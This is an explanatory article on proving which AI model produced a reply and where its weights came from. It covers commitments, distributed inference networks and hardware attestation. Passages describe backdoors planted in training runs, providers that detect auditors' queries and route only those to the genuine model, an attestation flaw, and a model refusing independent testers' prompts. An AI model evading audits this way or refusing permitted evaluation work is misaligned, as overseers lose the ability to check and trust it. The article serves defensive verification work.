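# Distributed and Verifiable AI Inference, and Proofs of Training Lineage and Weight Provenance

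## What has to be proved between training data and a model's reply

Verifiable AI is a field of computer science that studies how to give people evidence about AI models they rely on but cannot inspect. These are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model on large amounts of text. Running the trained model to get a reply is called inference. Most users never hold the weights. They send requests to a provider, the company that runs the model, which is often not the developer who trained it. Work on verifiable inference tries to establish whether a particular model produced a given reply. Work on weight provenance and training lineage tries to establish who released the weights and what data, code and earlier weights went into them.

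Suppose an insurance company wants a model to draft answers to claims letters. It chooses one whose developer has published the weights, tests it for a month on a few thousand old letters, and approves it. It then pays a provider for a model of the same name, because that costs less than running the model in-house. The drafts read well, but is the approved model writing them?

The company receives only text, like the client described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). It cannot tell from the drafts which model wrote them, or whether the provider stored the weights at lower precision than advertised or cut the answers short. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists more ways for a provider to save money: using a smaller model when traffic is heavy, skipping layers, truncating the context, using a cheaper hidden prompt, or returning a cached answer to a similar question. None of these shows in the text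 if the provider does it rarely enough. Such changes matter even when nobody is cheating, because employees may end up working with a different system from the one their company cleared, as *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) points out.

### How a model writes a reply

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. To write one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (152,064 of them in Qwen2.5-32B, the model that Solberg mainly works with). Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, which is called sampling. For example, if "approve" has probability 0.6, "reject" 0.3 and "defer" 0.1, they can be assigned the ranges 0 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, so a random number of 0.72 selects "reject". The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the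 model repeats the computation for the next one. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

So a reply depends on a few inputs, which Solberg writes as

$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where *y* is the reply, *W* the weights, *x* the prompt, *r* the seed that generates the random numbers, and *F* the exact arithmetic. A provider can cheat on any of them. The prompt *x* is usually longer than what the customer typed, because providers put instructions of their own in front. Under Solberg's protocol the client insists on seeing the complete sequence of tokens, since a proof about a prompt with a hidden opening is a proof about a different prompt. As for *r*, a provider that picks its own random numbers can rerun the model until it likes the answer. Solberg's client therefore sends a fresh random value, a nonce, and the protocol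 computes the seed from it. Even then the provider can refuse to answer until a nonce comes along that suits it, so the client has to count refusals.

Even honest parties can get different results when they compute *F*, because chips round their numbers and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Handling many customers' requests in one batch, or moving to another chip, can change the order. The resulting differences (numerical nondeterminism) are tiny, but if one of them changes the choice of a single token, every later token can change too. Two honest runs of the same model may therefore return different text, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

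The weights also change through ordinary processes such as quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation means storing the weights, or computing with them, at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits, which makes it far cheaper to serve but shifts its outputs slightly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that the quantised copy usually keeps the original's name. Fine-tuning changes a model further by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to a task or alter its behaviour.

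### Four separate claims

Several hand-overs lie between the training data and the insurer's draft letter. A developer gathers data and runs a training program, saving copies of the weights, or checkpoints, along the way. It releases one checkpoint as a file. A provider copies the file, perhaps quantises it, and loads it onto a server, which then answers the letters. There is a separate claim to prove at each step:

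- This training run, on this data, produced these weights.
- This file is the one the developer released.
- This server loaded that file.
- This reply came from it.

The release claim is the easiest to support, using two tools that ordinary software has relied on for decades. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different value, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same value. A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key, because only the holder can sign and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the developer signs the hash of its weights file, the insurer can hash its own copy and compare the two. If they match, the insurer has the released file, regardless of who supplied the copy.

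A valid hash and signature do not show how the developer made the file. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a training cluster and plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. The developer unknowingly signs the poisoned weights, so the hash, signature and record of origin are all valid. With conventional software, an outsider could often rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. This doesn't work for training, because two honest runs of the same recipe give different weights. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, likewise conclude that even for fully open models, publishing the code and data does not show that they produced these particular weights.

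Training claims also vary in strength. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that the trainer executed every update step correctly from proofs of a single property, such as that the trainer added the promised amount of noise to protect the privacy of people in the data. The second kind proves much less, and a reader who sees only "proof of training" could easily confuse the two.

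A genuine file also doesn't prove what happens on the server. The provider may keep the right file on disk and load another. Even with the right weights in memory, the operator can change the answers without touching the file. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case where the operator was also the developer. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Fable, dated 9 June 2026, disclosed that a classifier would look for users doing frontier language-model development and that the system would then silently degrade their replies, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. After public protest, Anthropic switched to visibly handing these users over to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If an operator did not disclose such an intervention, outsiders would find it very hard to notice, and a perfect record of the training run would not help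 them.

Proving which weights produced a reply also doesn't prove where those weights came from. Even if the insurer can prove conclusively that weights with a certain hash generated a certain letter, the weights may be stolen, poisoned, or trained on data nobody had the right to use. The letter may also be wrong, which no proof of origin can rule out.

To join the claims, each one has to refer to the same identifier as the next. The training proof ends with a hash of the weights file, the developer signs that hash, the server reports it, and the reply proof includes it. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) propose this kind of linking in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, and when they wrote, they knew of no system that achieved it from data to reply. The link is easily broken by accident. When a provider quantises the file, the hash changes, so the developer's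 signature no longer applies to what the server runs, and somebody has to show that the new file is a faithful conversion of the old one. Solberg handles this with a conversion program that always gives the same output, so anyone with the published weights can repeat the step.

Not everyone needs proof of the whole chain. The insurer ran its own tests, so it cares much less about how the developer trained the model than about whether each reply comes from the weights it tested. A regulator asking about copyrighted training data would have the opposite priorities.

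### Commitments, soundness and completeness

The identifier used throughout the chain is usually a commitment, a short value that the data's owner publishes so that any later change to the data can be detected. Balan and colleagues call a commitment binding if the owner cannot later match it to different data, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash is binding, but it hides the data poorly when outsiders can guess the contents. If a developer publishes the hash of either "yes" or "no", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the data before hashing prevents this.

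The hash of a whole file has another drawback: to check any part of it, the verifier needs all of it. A Merkle tree gets around this by hashing in pairs. Cut the weights into four pieces, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, and let *H* be the hash function:

$$h_A = H(A),\quad h_B = H(B),\quad h_C = H(C),\quad h_D = H(D)$$

$$\text{left} = H(h_A, h_B),\qquad \text{right} = H(h_C, h_D),\qquad \text{root} = H(\text{left}, \text{right})$$

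The owner publishes only the root. When a verifier later asks to see *C*, the owner sends it with two hashes, *h_D* and *left*. The verifier hashes *C*, hashes the result with *h_D* to get *right*, hashes *left* with *right*, and compares the outcome with the published root. If the owner altered *C*, the values do not match. The verifier never needs *A*, *B* or *D*. Each doubling of the number of pieces adds one hash to send, so a tree with about a million pieces needs only twenty hashes. The tree can also hold data other than weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the intermediate results of a model's run into such a tree and have the prover open a few at random.

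The prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the verifier checks it. A good checking procedure needs two properties. Soundness limits the chance that a false claim passes, and completeness means that a true claim from an honest prover passes. Either is trivial to achieve alone (a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound), so Song designs for both. A false claim should pass with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, even if the provider makes an enormous number of attempts, and an honest service should fail to produce a proof for at most about one reply in a million.

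Those odds apply to the claim exactly as Song states it, and under the default settings a provider can get just under half of the committed computation wrong and still pass every time. Song argues that the common ways of cheating far exceed this limit. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically all of the computation wrong. That seems a reasonable trade-off, and stricter settings are available at a higher cost, but a buyer who reads only "one in a trillion" would misunderstand the guarantee.

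A zero-knowledge proof adds secrecy to these two properties. It convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, which matters because many developers will not show anyone their weights.

### Who might cheat, and who wants proof

Providers can save money by cheating, and they need not cheat on every request. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which no single reply can expose. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints sold by unofficial resellers, and nearly half failed an identity check, though the researchers add that a mismatch does not establish intent.

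Customers often reach a provider through a router, a service that puts many companies' models behind one address. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as reasons a router may deliver the wrong model. Redistributors who repost weights are another weak point. Cesarano and Monperrus mention about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that could run attackers' code on any machine that loaded them. An intruder or disloyal employee can swap the weights or tamper with the output tokens. The developer can also misdescribe its own training. Aguirre and Millet expect competitive pressure to tempt even well-meaning firms to under-report how much training went into a model.

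*One Token Is Enough* (2026) ranks dishonest providers by effort: some substitute another model without trying to evade audits, some recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model, and some train or tune the substitute to imitate the genuine model's answers. A test that catches the first group may be useless against the other two.

Outside evaluators want proof as well as customers like the insurer, because they cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) observes. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers ran into a version of this problem when Claude Fable 5 refused some of their prompts and Anthropic's system passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also proposes FlashProve, its prototype for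 proving replies cryptographically, for regulators who might let providers serve only approved models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Developers also want evidence about their own systems. Anthropic reported in a 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it now signs all its internal token traffic, and that the signatures had already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

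The problem is hardest between rival states. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes governments and developers that might agree to limit dangerous AI work and would need credible evidence that the others were complying. The party being checked owns the data centre and the chips that generate the evidence, and it has to prove that some computation did *not* happen. Proving where a million replies came from would not show what the rest of the data centre was doing, so the workshop's participants also discussed outside measurements such as power consumption.

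### What the verifier has to trust

Every method leaves the verifier trusting something. The table sorts the main families by what that is.

| Method | What the verifier gets | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A report, signed by a chip, of the software it is running | The chip maker, its handling of keys, and the chip's resistance to physical attack |
| Recomputation | The result of running the same request again | A second computer and whoever runs it |
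| Statistical tests | A comparison of many replies with a reference | The statistics, and the reference copy of the model |
| Cryptographic proof | A file that passes the check if the computation was right | Cryptographic assumptions, and the source of the published commitment |
| Signed record | A signed statement about a file or a reply | The signer |

Attestation means a signed statement about an artifact or a computation. Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a chip that can sign such a statement. Recomputation can take little compute if it happens only on demand. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that accepts results by default, reruns them when somebody objects, and fines operators it catches cheating. But whoever reruns the model needs the weights, and Song points out that the customer of a closed model never has them. Song criticizes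 signed receipts from the provider more bluntly, because they are statements by the party under suspicion. The receipts do help against an intruder downstream of the provider, who lacks the signing key.

Cryptographic proof requires trusting the fewest things. Solberg argues that it is the only method that lets anyone check a reply at any later time without the weights, relying only on cryptographic assumptions. The verifier still has to obtain the commitment, and if the insurer takes it from the provider's own server, a dishonest provider can commit to the cheap model and then give a valid proof that the cheap model wrote the letter.

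## Running one model across many machines

BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, takes up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in AI often have far less memory, and a gaming card may have 8 gigabytes. Several machines therefore have to share the work, and how they share it determines how many parties a customer like the insurer has to check.

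In an operator's cluster, one company owns all the machines and connects them with fast cables. The GPUs can therefore split every layer of the model between them and exchange partial results after each layer. This would be too slow over the internet, because with 80 layers and 40 milliseconds per exchange, a single token would take more than three seconds. The company that owns the cluster is responsible for everything that happens in it.

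A marketplace sends each request to one of many providers, and each provider runs the whole model. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out GPUs and trains open models, named two outside providers, Parasail and Nebius, for its model INTELLECT-3, according to Sacra's *Prime Intellect enables multi-provider inference*. A marketplace doesn't need a central router. In *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026), every machine keeps a rough estimate of which prompts its peers have already started processing, and forwards each request to the machine that can reuse the most work. An outdated estimate delays the reply but does not change its content. In a marketplace, the insurer has the same problem as with a single provider, repeated for each provider.

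A layer-splitting network divides one copy of the model among machines that belong to different people, none of whom may hold all of it. Each token passes through every machine, so one dishonest participant can spoil the whole reply.

### How layer splitting works

A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block takes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and returns an updated list of the same length. The blocks run in order, so engineers can cut the stack between any two of them. Petals, the system that Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, introduced, works like this:

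1. Each volunteer's machine, or server, loads as many consecutive blocks as its GPU can hold. It lists them in a directory that all the machines share.
2. The user's own computer, the client, keeps the small tables that turn tokens into hidden states and the final hidden state into scores. For BLOOM these are less than 3% of the weights.
3. The client measures the delay to nearby servers and picks a chain that covers every block.
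4. For each new token, the client sends a hidden state to the first server, which runs its blocks and passes the result on.
5. The last server returns the final hidden state. The client computes the scores, chooses the next token and starts another round.

Each block also needs information from all the earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing it, each server caches intermediate results for its own blocks. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) gives a total cache size of 9.6 gigabytes for one conversation of 2,048 tokens, in a model with 96 layers and hidden states of 12,288 numbers. The caches stay on their servers, and only the newest token's hidden state has to be sent from one server to the next.

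When a server leaves, its cache is lost, so the client keeps a copy of every hidden state that went into each part of the chain. It finds another server with the same blocks and resends the copies, and the new server rebuilds the cache in one pass. At 16 kilobytes per token, a 2,000-token conversation comes to 33 megabytes, which takes under three seconds to send at 100 megabits per second.

In 2023 Borzunov and colleagues compared resending with restarting from scratch after a failure. They split a small version of BLOOM over four GPUs, generated 1,024 tokens and made one transfer in a thousand fail. Generation ran at 7.76 tokens per second with resending and 0.48 with restarting. Restarting was slow because 1,024 tokens need about 4,000 transfers, and fewer than one attempt in fifty completes that many without a failure. When no transfers failed, the restart method was faster, at 15.5 tokens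 per second against 10.7.

When a departing server was the only one with its blocks, other Petals servers eventually fill the gap, because they regularly check whether switching to other blocks would speed up the network. Parallax, a newer system (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), reassigns layers across the whole network if any are missing. Working out the new plan takes under 10 milliseconds for 256 GPUs, though the affected machines then have to load new weights.

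### Why distance makes it slow

The time for one round through the chain is roughly

$$t = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_i + \lambda_i + \frac{B\,d}{S_i}\right),$$

where *n* is the number of hops between machines, *c* the computing time, *λ* the delay on the link, *d* the size of one hidden state, *B* the number of requests travelling together, and *S* the link's speed. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, use this model to plan their own system, BloomBee.

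If the hidden state has 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each, every hop sends about 16 kilobytes per token, which takes 1.3 milliseconds at 100 megabits per second. Network latency adds much more: eight hops at 40 milliseconds each add 320 milliseconds to every token, so a single reply appears at about three tokens per second even if the GPUs take no time. A 400-token claims letter would take over two minutes, and more bandwidth would barely help.

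Borzunov and colleagues found that network delay slowed inference more than reduced bandwidth did. Running the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on three servers, they got 2.29 tokens per second at both 1 gigabit and 100 megabits per second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 cut the speed to 1.57 tokens per second. This added about 200 milliseconds per token, which matches four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds each, from the client to the first server, twice between servers, and back to the client.

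The obvious remedy is to shorten the chain of machines. Storing BLOOM at 8 bits per weight instead of 16 cuts the number of 8-gigabyte GPUs it needs from 44 to 22, which halves the number of hops. Parallax looks for the plan with the fewest stages and keeps each copy of the model within one region.

Batching sends the hidden states of many requests together, so they share the delay. Speculative decoding produces more tokens per round. A small model on the client's side guesses several tokens ahead, the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, and the client keeps the ones it accepts. The table applies the formula to both methods, assuming eight hops of 40 milliseconds, links of 100 megabits per second and no computing time. The speculative rows assume the client sends 16 candidate tokens per round and keeps three.

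| Setup | Data per hop | Time per round | Tokens per second, all replies | Tokens per second, each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 16 KB | 0.33 s | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 32 replies in a batch | 524 KB | 0.66 s | 49 | 1.5 |
| One reply, speculative | 262 KB | 0.49 s | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 32 replies, speculative | 8.4 MB | 5.7 s | 17 | 0.5 |

Each technique works well alone, but together they overload the link. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran a 30-billion-weight model on three servers with 32 requests at a time. Speculative decoding, with the least promising guesses already discarded, raised total throughput from 104 to 117 tokens per second on a 45-gigabit-per-second link, but lowered it from 95 to 75 at 250 megabits per second. BloomBee therefore turns speculative decoding off on slow connections and splits the batch into smaller groups, so that a GPU can work on one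 group while the results of another are in transit. This raised throughput by about 40% at 20 megabits per second.

### Networks that people have run

In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on 14 small servers in homes and university labs across Europe and North America. A single user got 0.83 tokens per second, more than four times the speed of running the model on one GPU. A single GPU had to copy the weights in from ordinary memory for every token, which takes at least 5.5 seconds.

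BloomBee extends the Petals code. Using one GPU each in California, New Jersey and Canada, it generated a total of 108 tokens per second across 32 requests, compared with 89 for Petals on the same machines. Each request got about 3.4 tokens per second, which is fast enough to process a batch of documents overnight but slow for a conversation. Chen and colleagues say they are aiming at offline work.

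Tong and colleagues tested Parallax on seven gaming GPUs in several data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between machines. Under heavy load, Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, against 0.11 for an older system called HexGen. They also report that the slowest 1% of requests took at least 78 milliseconds, against 207 for HexGen. Those times look far too short for whole replies, so the ratio between them is probably more reliable than the units. The 10-millisecond delay is also favourable, so we can infer little from this test about performance over home connections.

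The largest of these runs came from Prime Intellect. In April 2025, its *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) previewed software for consumer GPUs and internet delays of 100 milliseconds. The company then invited anyone with a GPU to join a run that June (*SYNTHETIC-2*, 2025). By July, 1,253 GPUs had produced four million worked answers to maths, coding and other reasoning tasks (*SYNTHETIC-2 Release*, 2025). Some answers came from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and the rest from smaller models. When a machine failed, the software dissolved its group and gave the work to another group.

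Most of the GPUs in Prime Intellect's project were in data centres rather than home computers. The participants included 92 servers with eight data-centre GPUs each, which made up 736 of the 1,253 GPUs. The example settings that the company published for DeepSeek-R1-0528 put the model on one such server or split its layers across two. The company reported the number of answers produced but not the tokens per second. By October 2026, according to Sacra, it was selling training on GPUs that it managed itself.

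Gensyn, another decentralised AI network, says its test network had over 165,000 users and two million trained models by December 2025 (AAP, *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*). These figures cover training and don't measure how fast the network can answer a prompt. Gensyn's first application on the live network, Delphi, opened on 22 April 2026 as an information market in which AI models decide the outcomes. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* describes a design that lets others rerun Delphi's computation on different devices and get identical results.

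It is unclear whether any of this saves money. At an assumed price of $0.56 per GPU-hour, Chen and colleagues' two-GPU setup produced about 150,000 tokens per dollar on their slowest simulated link. They compared it with other decentralised systems but not with a commercial service. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call for rigorous cost comparisons with centralised services across the field.

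### What a participant can do wrong

If 2% of the servers in a network cheat and a client picks eight at random for each reply, about 15% of its replies will pass through at least one cheating server. Participants also have a motive to cheat if the network pays them, since a server that skips the arithmetic earns the same reward for less electricity. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists most of the following problems in designing a protocol for such networks.

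| What goes wrong | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped work | A server invents a hidden state or reuses an old one | Rerunning that server's blocks on the same input |
| Lower precision | A server loads 4-bit weights where the network agreed on 8-bit | A rerun whose tolerance is wide enough for rounding and too narrow for cheaper weights |
| Altered intermediate values | A server shifts the hidden state to steer the answer | A rerun, plus signed hashes at every hand-over |
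| Wrong token or early stop | The machine that picks tokens ignores the model's scores or ends the reply early | Recomputing the random draw from a fixed seed |
| Collusion | A checker approves a partner's work without looking | Randomly chosen checkers and a way to appeal |
| Dishonest scheduling | Whoever assigns the jobs sends them to friendly checkers | Public randomness and signed messages |
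| Exposure of prompts | A server reads the user's text | Isolated hardware, or servers the user trusts |

A network does not have to check each of the eight servers every time. Prime Intellect checks the output of the last stage, reasoning that it can be right only if every earlier stage was right. If the check fails, the verifier replays the stages in order until it finds the first faulty one, and that machine loses its reward. The verifier compares compact fingerprints of the hidden states.

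Finding the culprit also requires a record of what each server received. Otherwise server 4 can blame server 3 for a bad hidden state, and server 3 can say it sent a good one. If both sign a hash of the data at the hand-over, the client can see who is lying. Petals rounds hidden states before sending them to save bandwidth, so both servers, and anyone who reruns the work, have to hash the rounded version.

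The risk of a wrong token depends on which machine picks it. In Petals, the client holds the output table and picks each token, so a server can corrupt the scores but cannot replace the token the client picks. In SYNTHETIC-2, the last machine in the group picked the token and sent it back to the first. Prime Intellect had to extend its checks because correct hidden states do not prove that the machine sampled from them correctly.

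Collusion is harder to prevent, because the checkers may take part in it. One person may also register many machines and end up checking their own work. Wang and colleagues assume that most checkers in the network are honest, even if those on a particular panel are not, and let a losing party appeal once to a new panel. They also give inference jobs and checking jobs the same message format, so that a server can't tell them apart and act honestly on only one kind.

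None of these checks keeps the prompt private. The first server in a Petals chain receives hidden states that the client looked up in a public table, so it can reverse the lookup to recover the text. An ordinary provider can also read the prompt, but the insurer knows who that provider is and has a contract with it. Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private network. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) instead divides the model between the user's own device and a single untrusted cloud server. A chain of anonymous volunteers is a poor choice for claims letters, which may contain medical details, even if every volunteer computes correctly.

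## Hardware that reports which model it is running

Catching a cheating volunteer requires rerunning the work on another machine. Hardware attestation avoids this by having the processor sign a statement that identifies the program it is running. The insurer could ask its provider for this statement before sending any claims letters, and the provider could not edit it as long as the chip works as its maker intended.

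That program runs in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but not data that a computation is using. Running a model requires direct access to the values of the weights and the prompt, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* points out, and without isolation the server's operator could read or change them while the model runs.

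Intel's older SGX technology protects selected parts of one application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, so existing programs can run inside it with few changes. Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors and focus on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

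### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets a verifier find out which software started on a distant machine. For the insurer it would go like this:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker gives each processor a secret of its own and certifies a signing key that belongs to that processor. Anyone can trace the certificate back to a root key that the maker publishes.
2. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor measures it, which means hashing the software as it loads. On the servers of Tinfoil, a company that hosts models inside TEEs, the firmware comes first, followed by the kernel, the core of the operating system.
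3. Software inside the virtual machine creates a pair of keys. The secret key stays inside, and the public key goes to anyone who asks.
4. The insurer sends a fresh nonce.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the nonce and the public key.
6. The insurer checks the signature against the maker's certificates, makes sure that the maker has not revoked them, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.
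7. From then on, the software inside signs each reply with its secret key, and the insurer checks the signature with the public key from the report.

In a typical scheme the measurement is a chain of hashes. If *c*₁ to *cₙ* are the pieces of software in the order they load, then

$$m_0 = 0,\qquad m_i = H\big(m_{i-1},\, H(c_i)\big),$$

and the final value *mₙ* depends on every piece. A tampered kernel cannot hide itself, because its hash enters the chain before it runs. With *N* for the nonce, *pk* and *sk* for the public and secret keys, and *x* and *y* for prompt and reply as before, the report *R* and the signature *s* on a reply are

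$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m_n,\, H(N, pk)\big),\qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(x),\, H(y),\, N'\big),$$

where *N′* is a new nonce for that request. Without *N*, the provider could replay a report from last month, when the server ran the right software. Without *pk*, it could keep one honest server for producing reports and answer its customers from another.

The comparison in step 6 is useful only if the insurer has the right expected value, because a hash alone doesn't identify unfamiliar software. *CoRIM* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, defines a common format for giving verifiers reference values for approved software and endorsements of the hardware. Manufacturers, distributors or device owners might supply these. If the provider publishes its source code and anyone can rebuild the identical program from it, the insurer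 can compute the reference value without the provider's help.

With closed software, the insurer can tell that something changed but not what. A provider that added a hidden filter to degrade some replies, like the one Anthropic disclosed for Claude Fable, would have to alter the measured software, which would change the measurement. A routine bug fix would also change it.

A report also describes the machine as it was at start-up. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public review draft from the American research organisation MITRE, therefore includes a policy on how often to repeat attestation.

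Even a fresh and valid report does not prove that the insurer is connected to the machine that produced it. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with the kind of encryption that web browsers use. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). With all seven, a client could check a genuine server and then send its data to a compromised one. The flaw affects real products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Signed replies might expose the switch if the compromised machine lacks the right key, but only after the insurer has sent it the claims letter.

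### Adding the GPU and the weights

GPUs have their own memory, outside the processor's protected area. NVIDIA's H100 and newer Blackwell GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works with an Intel TDX virtual machine. The GPU starts up in its confidential state and produces its own signed report. It releases the keys for an encrypted session only after the evidence passes verification. The hardware then encrypts all traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs if the server has several.

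The insurer now gets two reports, one on the processor and one on the GPU. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the same nonce covers both, so nobody can pair a new report on one with an old report on the other.

Neither report covers the model, though. The measurement describes what the machine loaded at start-up, and the machine reads the weights from disk later. A provider could attest genuine software and then load a cheaper model to write an insurer's letters, and the measurement would be the same.

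*How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes a system that closes this gap by measuring a hash of the weights at start-up, along with the code that will enforce it. Tinfoil's tool, Modelwrap, cuts the weights file into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. Tinfoil then puts the tree's 32-byte root into the kernel's start-up settings, which the processor measures. Whenever the model server reads a block from disk, a Linux component called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root, and the read fails if the result does not match. The chip signs its report before the weights load, but the report already proves that the machine can read only those weights from that disk.

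The extra storage is small. One 4-kilobyte block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so each level of the tree is 128 times smaller than the one below it, and the whole tree adds

$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \cdots = \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.8\%,$$

which is what Tinfoil measured. A 140-gigabyte file has about 34 million blocks and needs four levels. Building the package took 4 minutes for a 183-gigabyte model and 13 minutes for one of 554 gigabytes. In the worst case, when every block comes from disk, loading took about 80% longer with the checks. After that the weights sit in GPU memory and the checks no longer cost anything.

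Anyone can check a public model by downloading the same release, running Modelwrap and comparing roots. Customers of a private model can check only that the root has not changed, which may be enough for the insurer after its month of testing.

Because dm-verity checks every read, it can detect changes the machine's owner makes to the disk after the file arrives. A server that checks a developer's signature only on arrival would miss those changes. MITRE's draft has another approach, authenticated encryption, where decryption fails if anyone has altered the file.

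These checks cover only the bytes read from disk. Once the weights are in memory, the approved software could still round them to lower precision or add a hidden instruction before the prompt. The measurement covers that software, so the provider can't add such behavior later without detection, but someone has to read the code to know that it wasn't there from the start.

### What confidential mode costs

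Published slowdowns range from zero to more than a third, and much of the difference comes from the software that feeds the GPU. The table gives the loss in tokens per second compared with the same machine in ordinary mode.

| Hardware | Model | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 7 billion weights | 10 requests per second | 15% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 billion | 5 requests per second | 17% |
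| One Blackwell B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion | 1 to 32 requests at once | under 1% |
| Four B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 at once, replies of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once, replies of 2,048 tokens | about 3% |
| Eight B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once, replies of 256 tokens | 14% |

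The H100 rows come from Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They work at Mozilla and ran their tests on a Google Cloud server. Their own figures are 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the gap by the slower speed. In confidential mode, the wait for the first token also grew by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. The larger model stopped speeding up at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in ordinary mode. They suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a first guess. They did not trace which steps took the extra time.

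Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, traced the slowdown to communication between the processor and the GPU. They ran every test on the same server with confidential mode on and off, and found that the GPU's arithmetic takes almost no extra time. Each command that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, because it travels over an encrypted channel. The widely used serving program vLLM sends about 185 commands for every step that produces a token, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds per step. With eight requests at a time on a 9-billion-weight model, a step took 4.5 milliseconds in ordinary mode and 6.8 in confidential mode, a difference of 2.3 milliseconds, which almost exactly matches the prediction.

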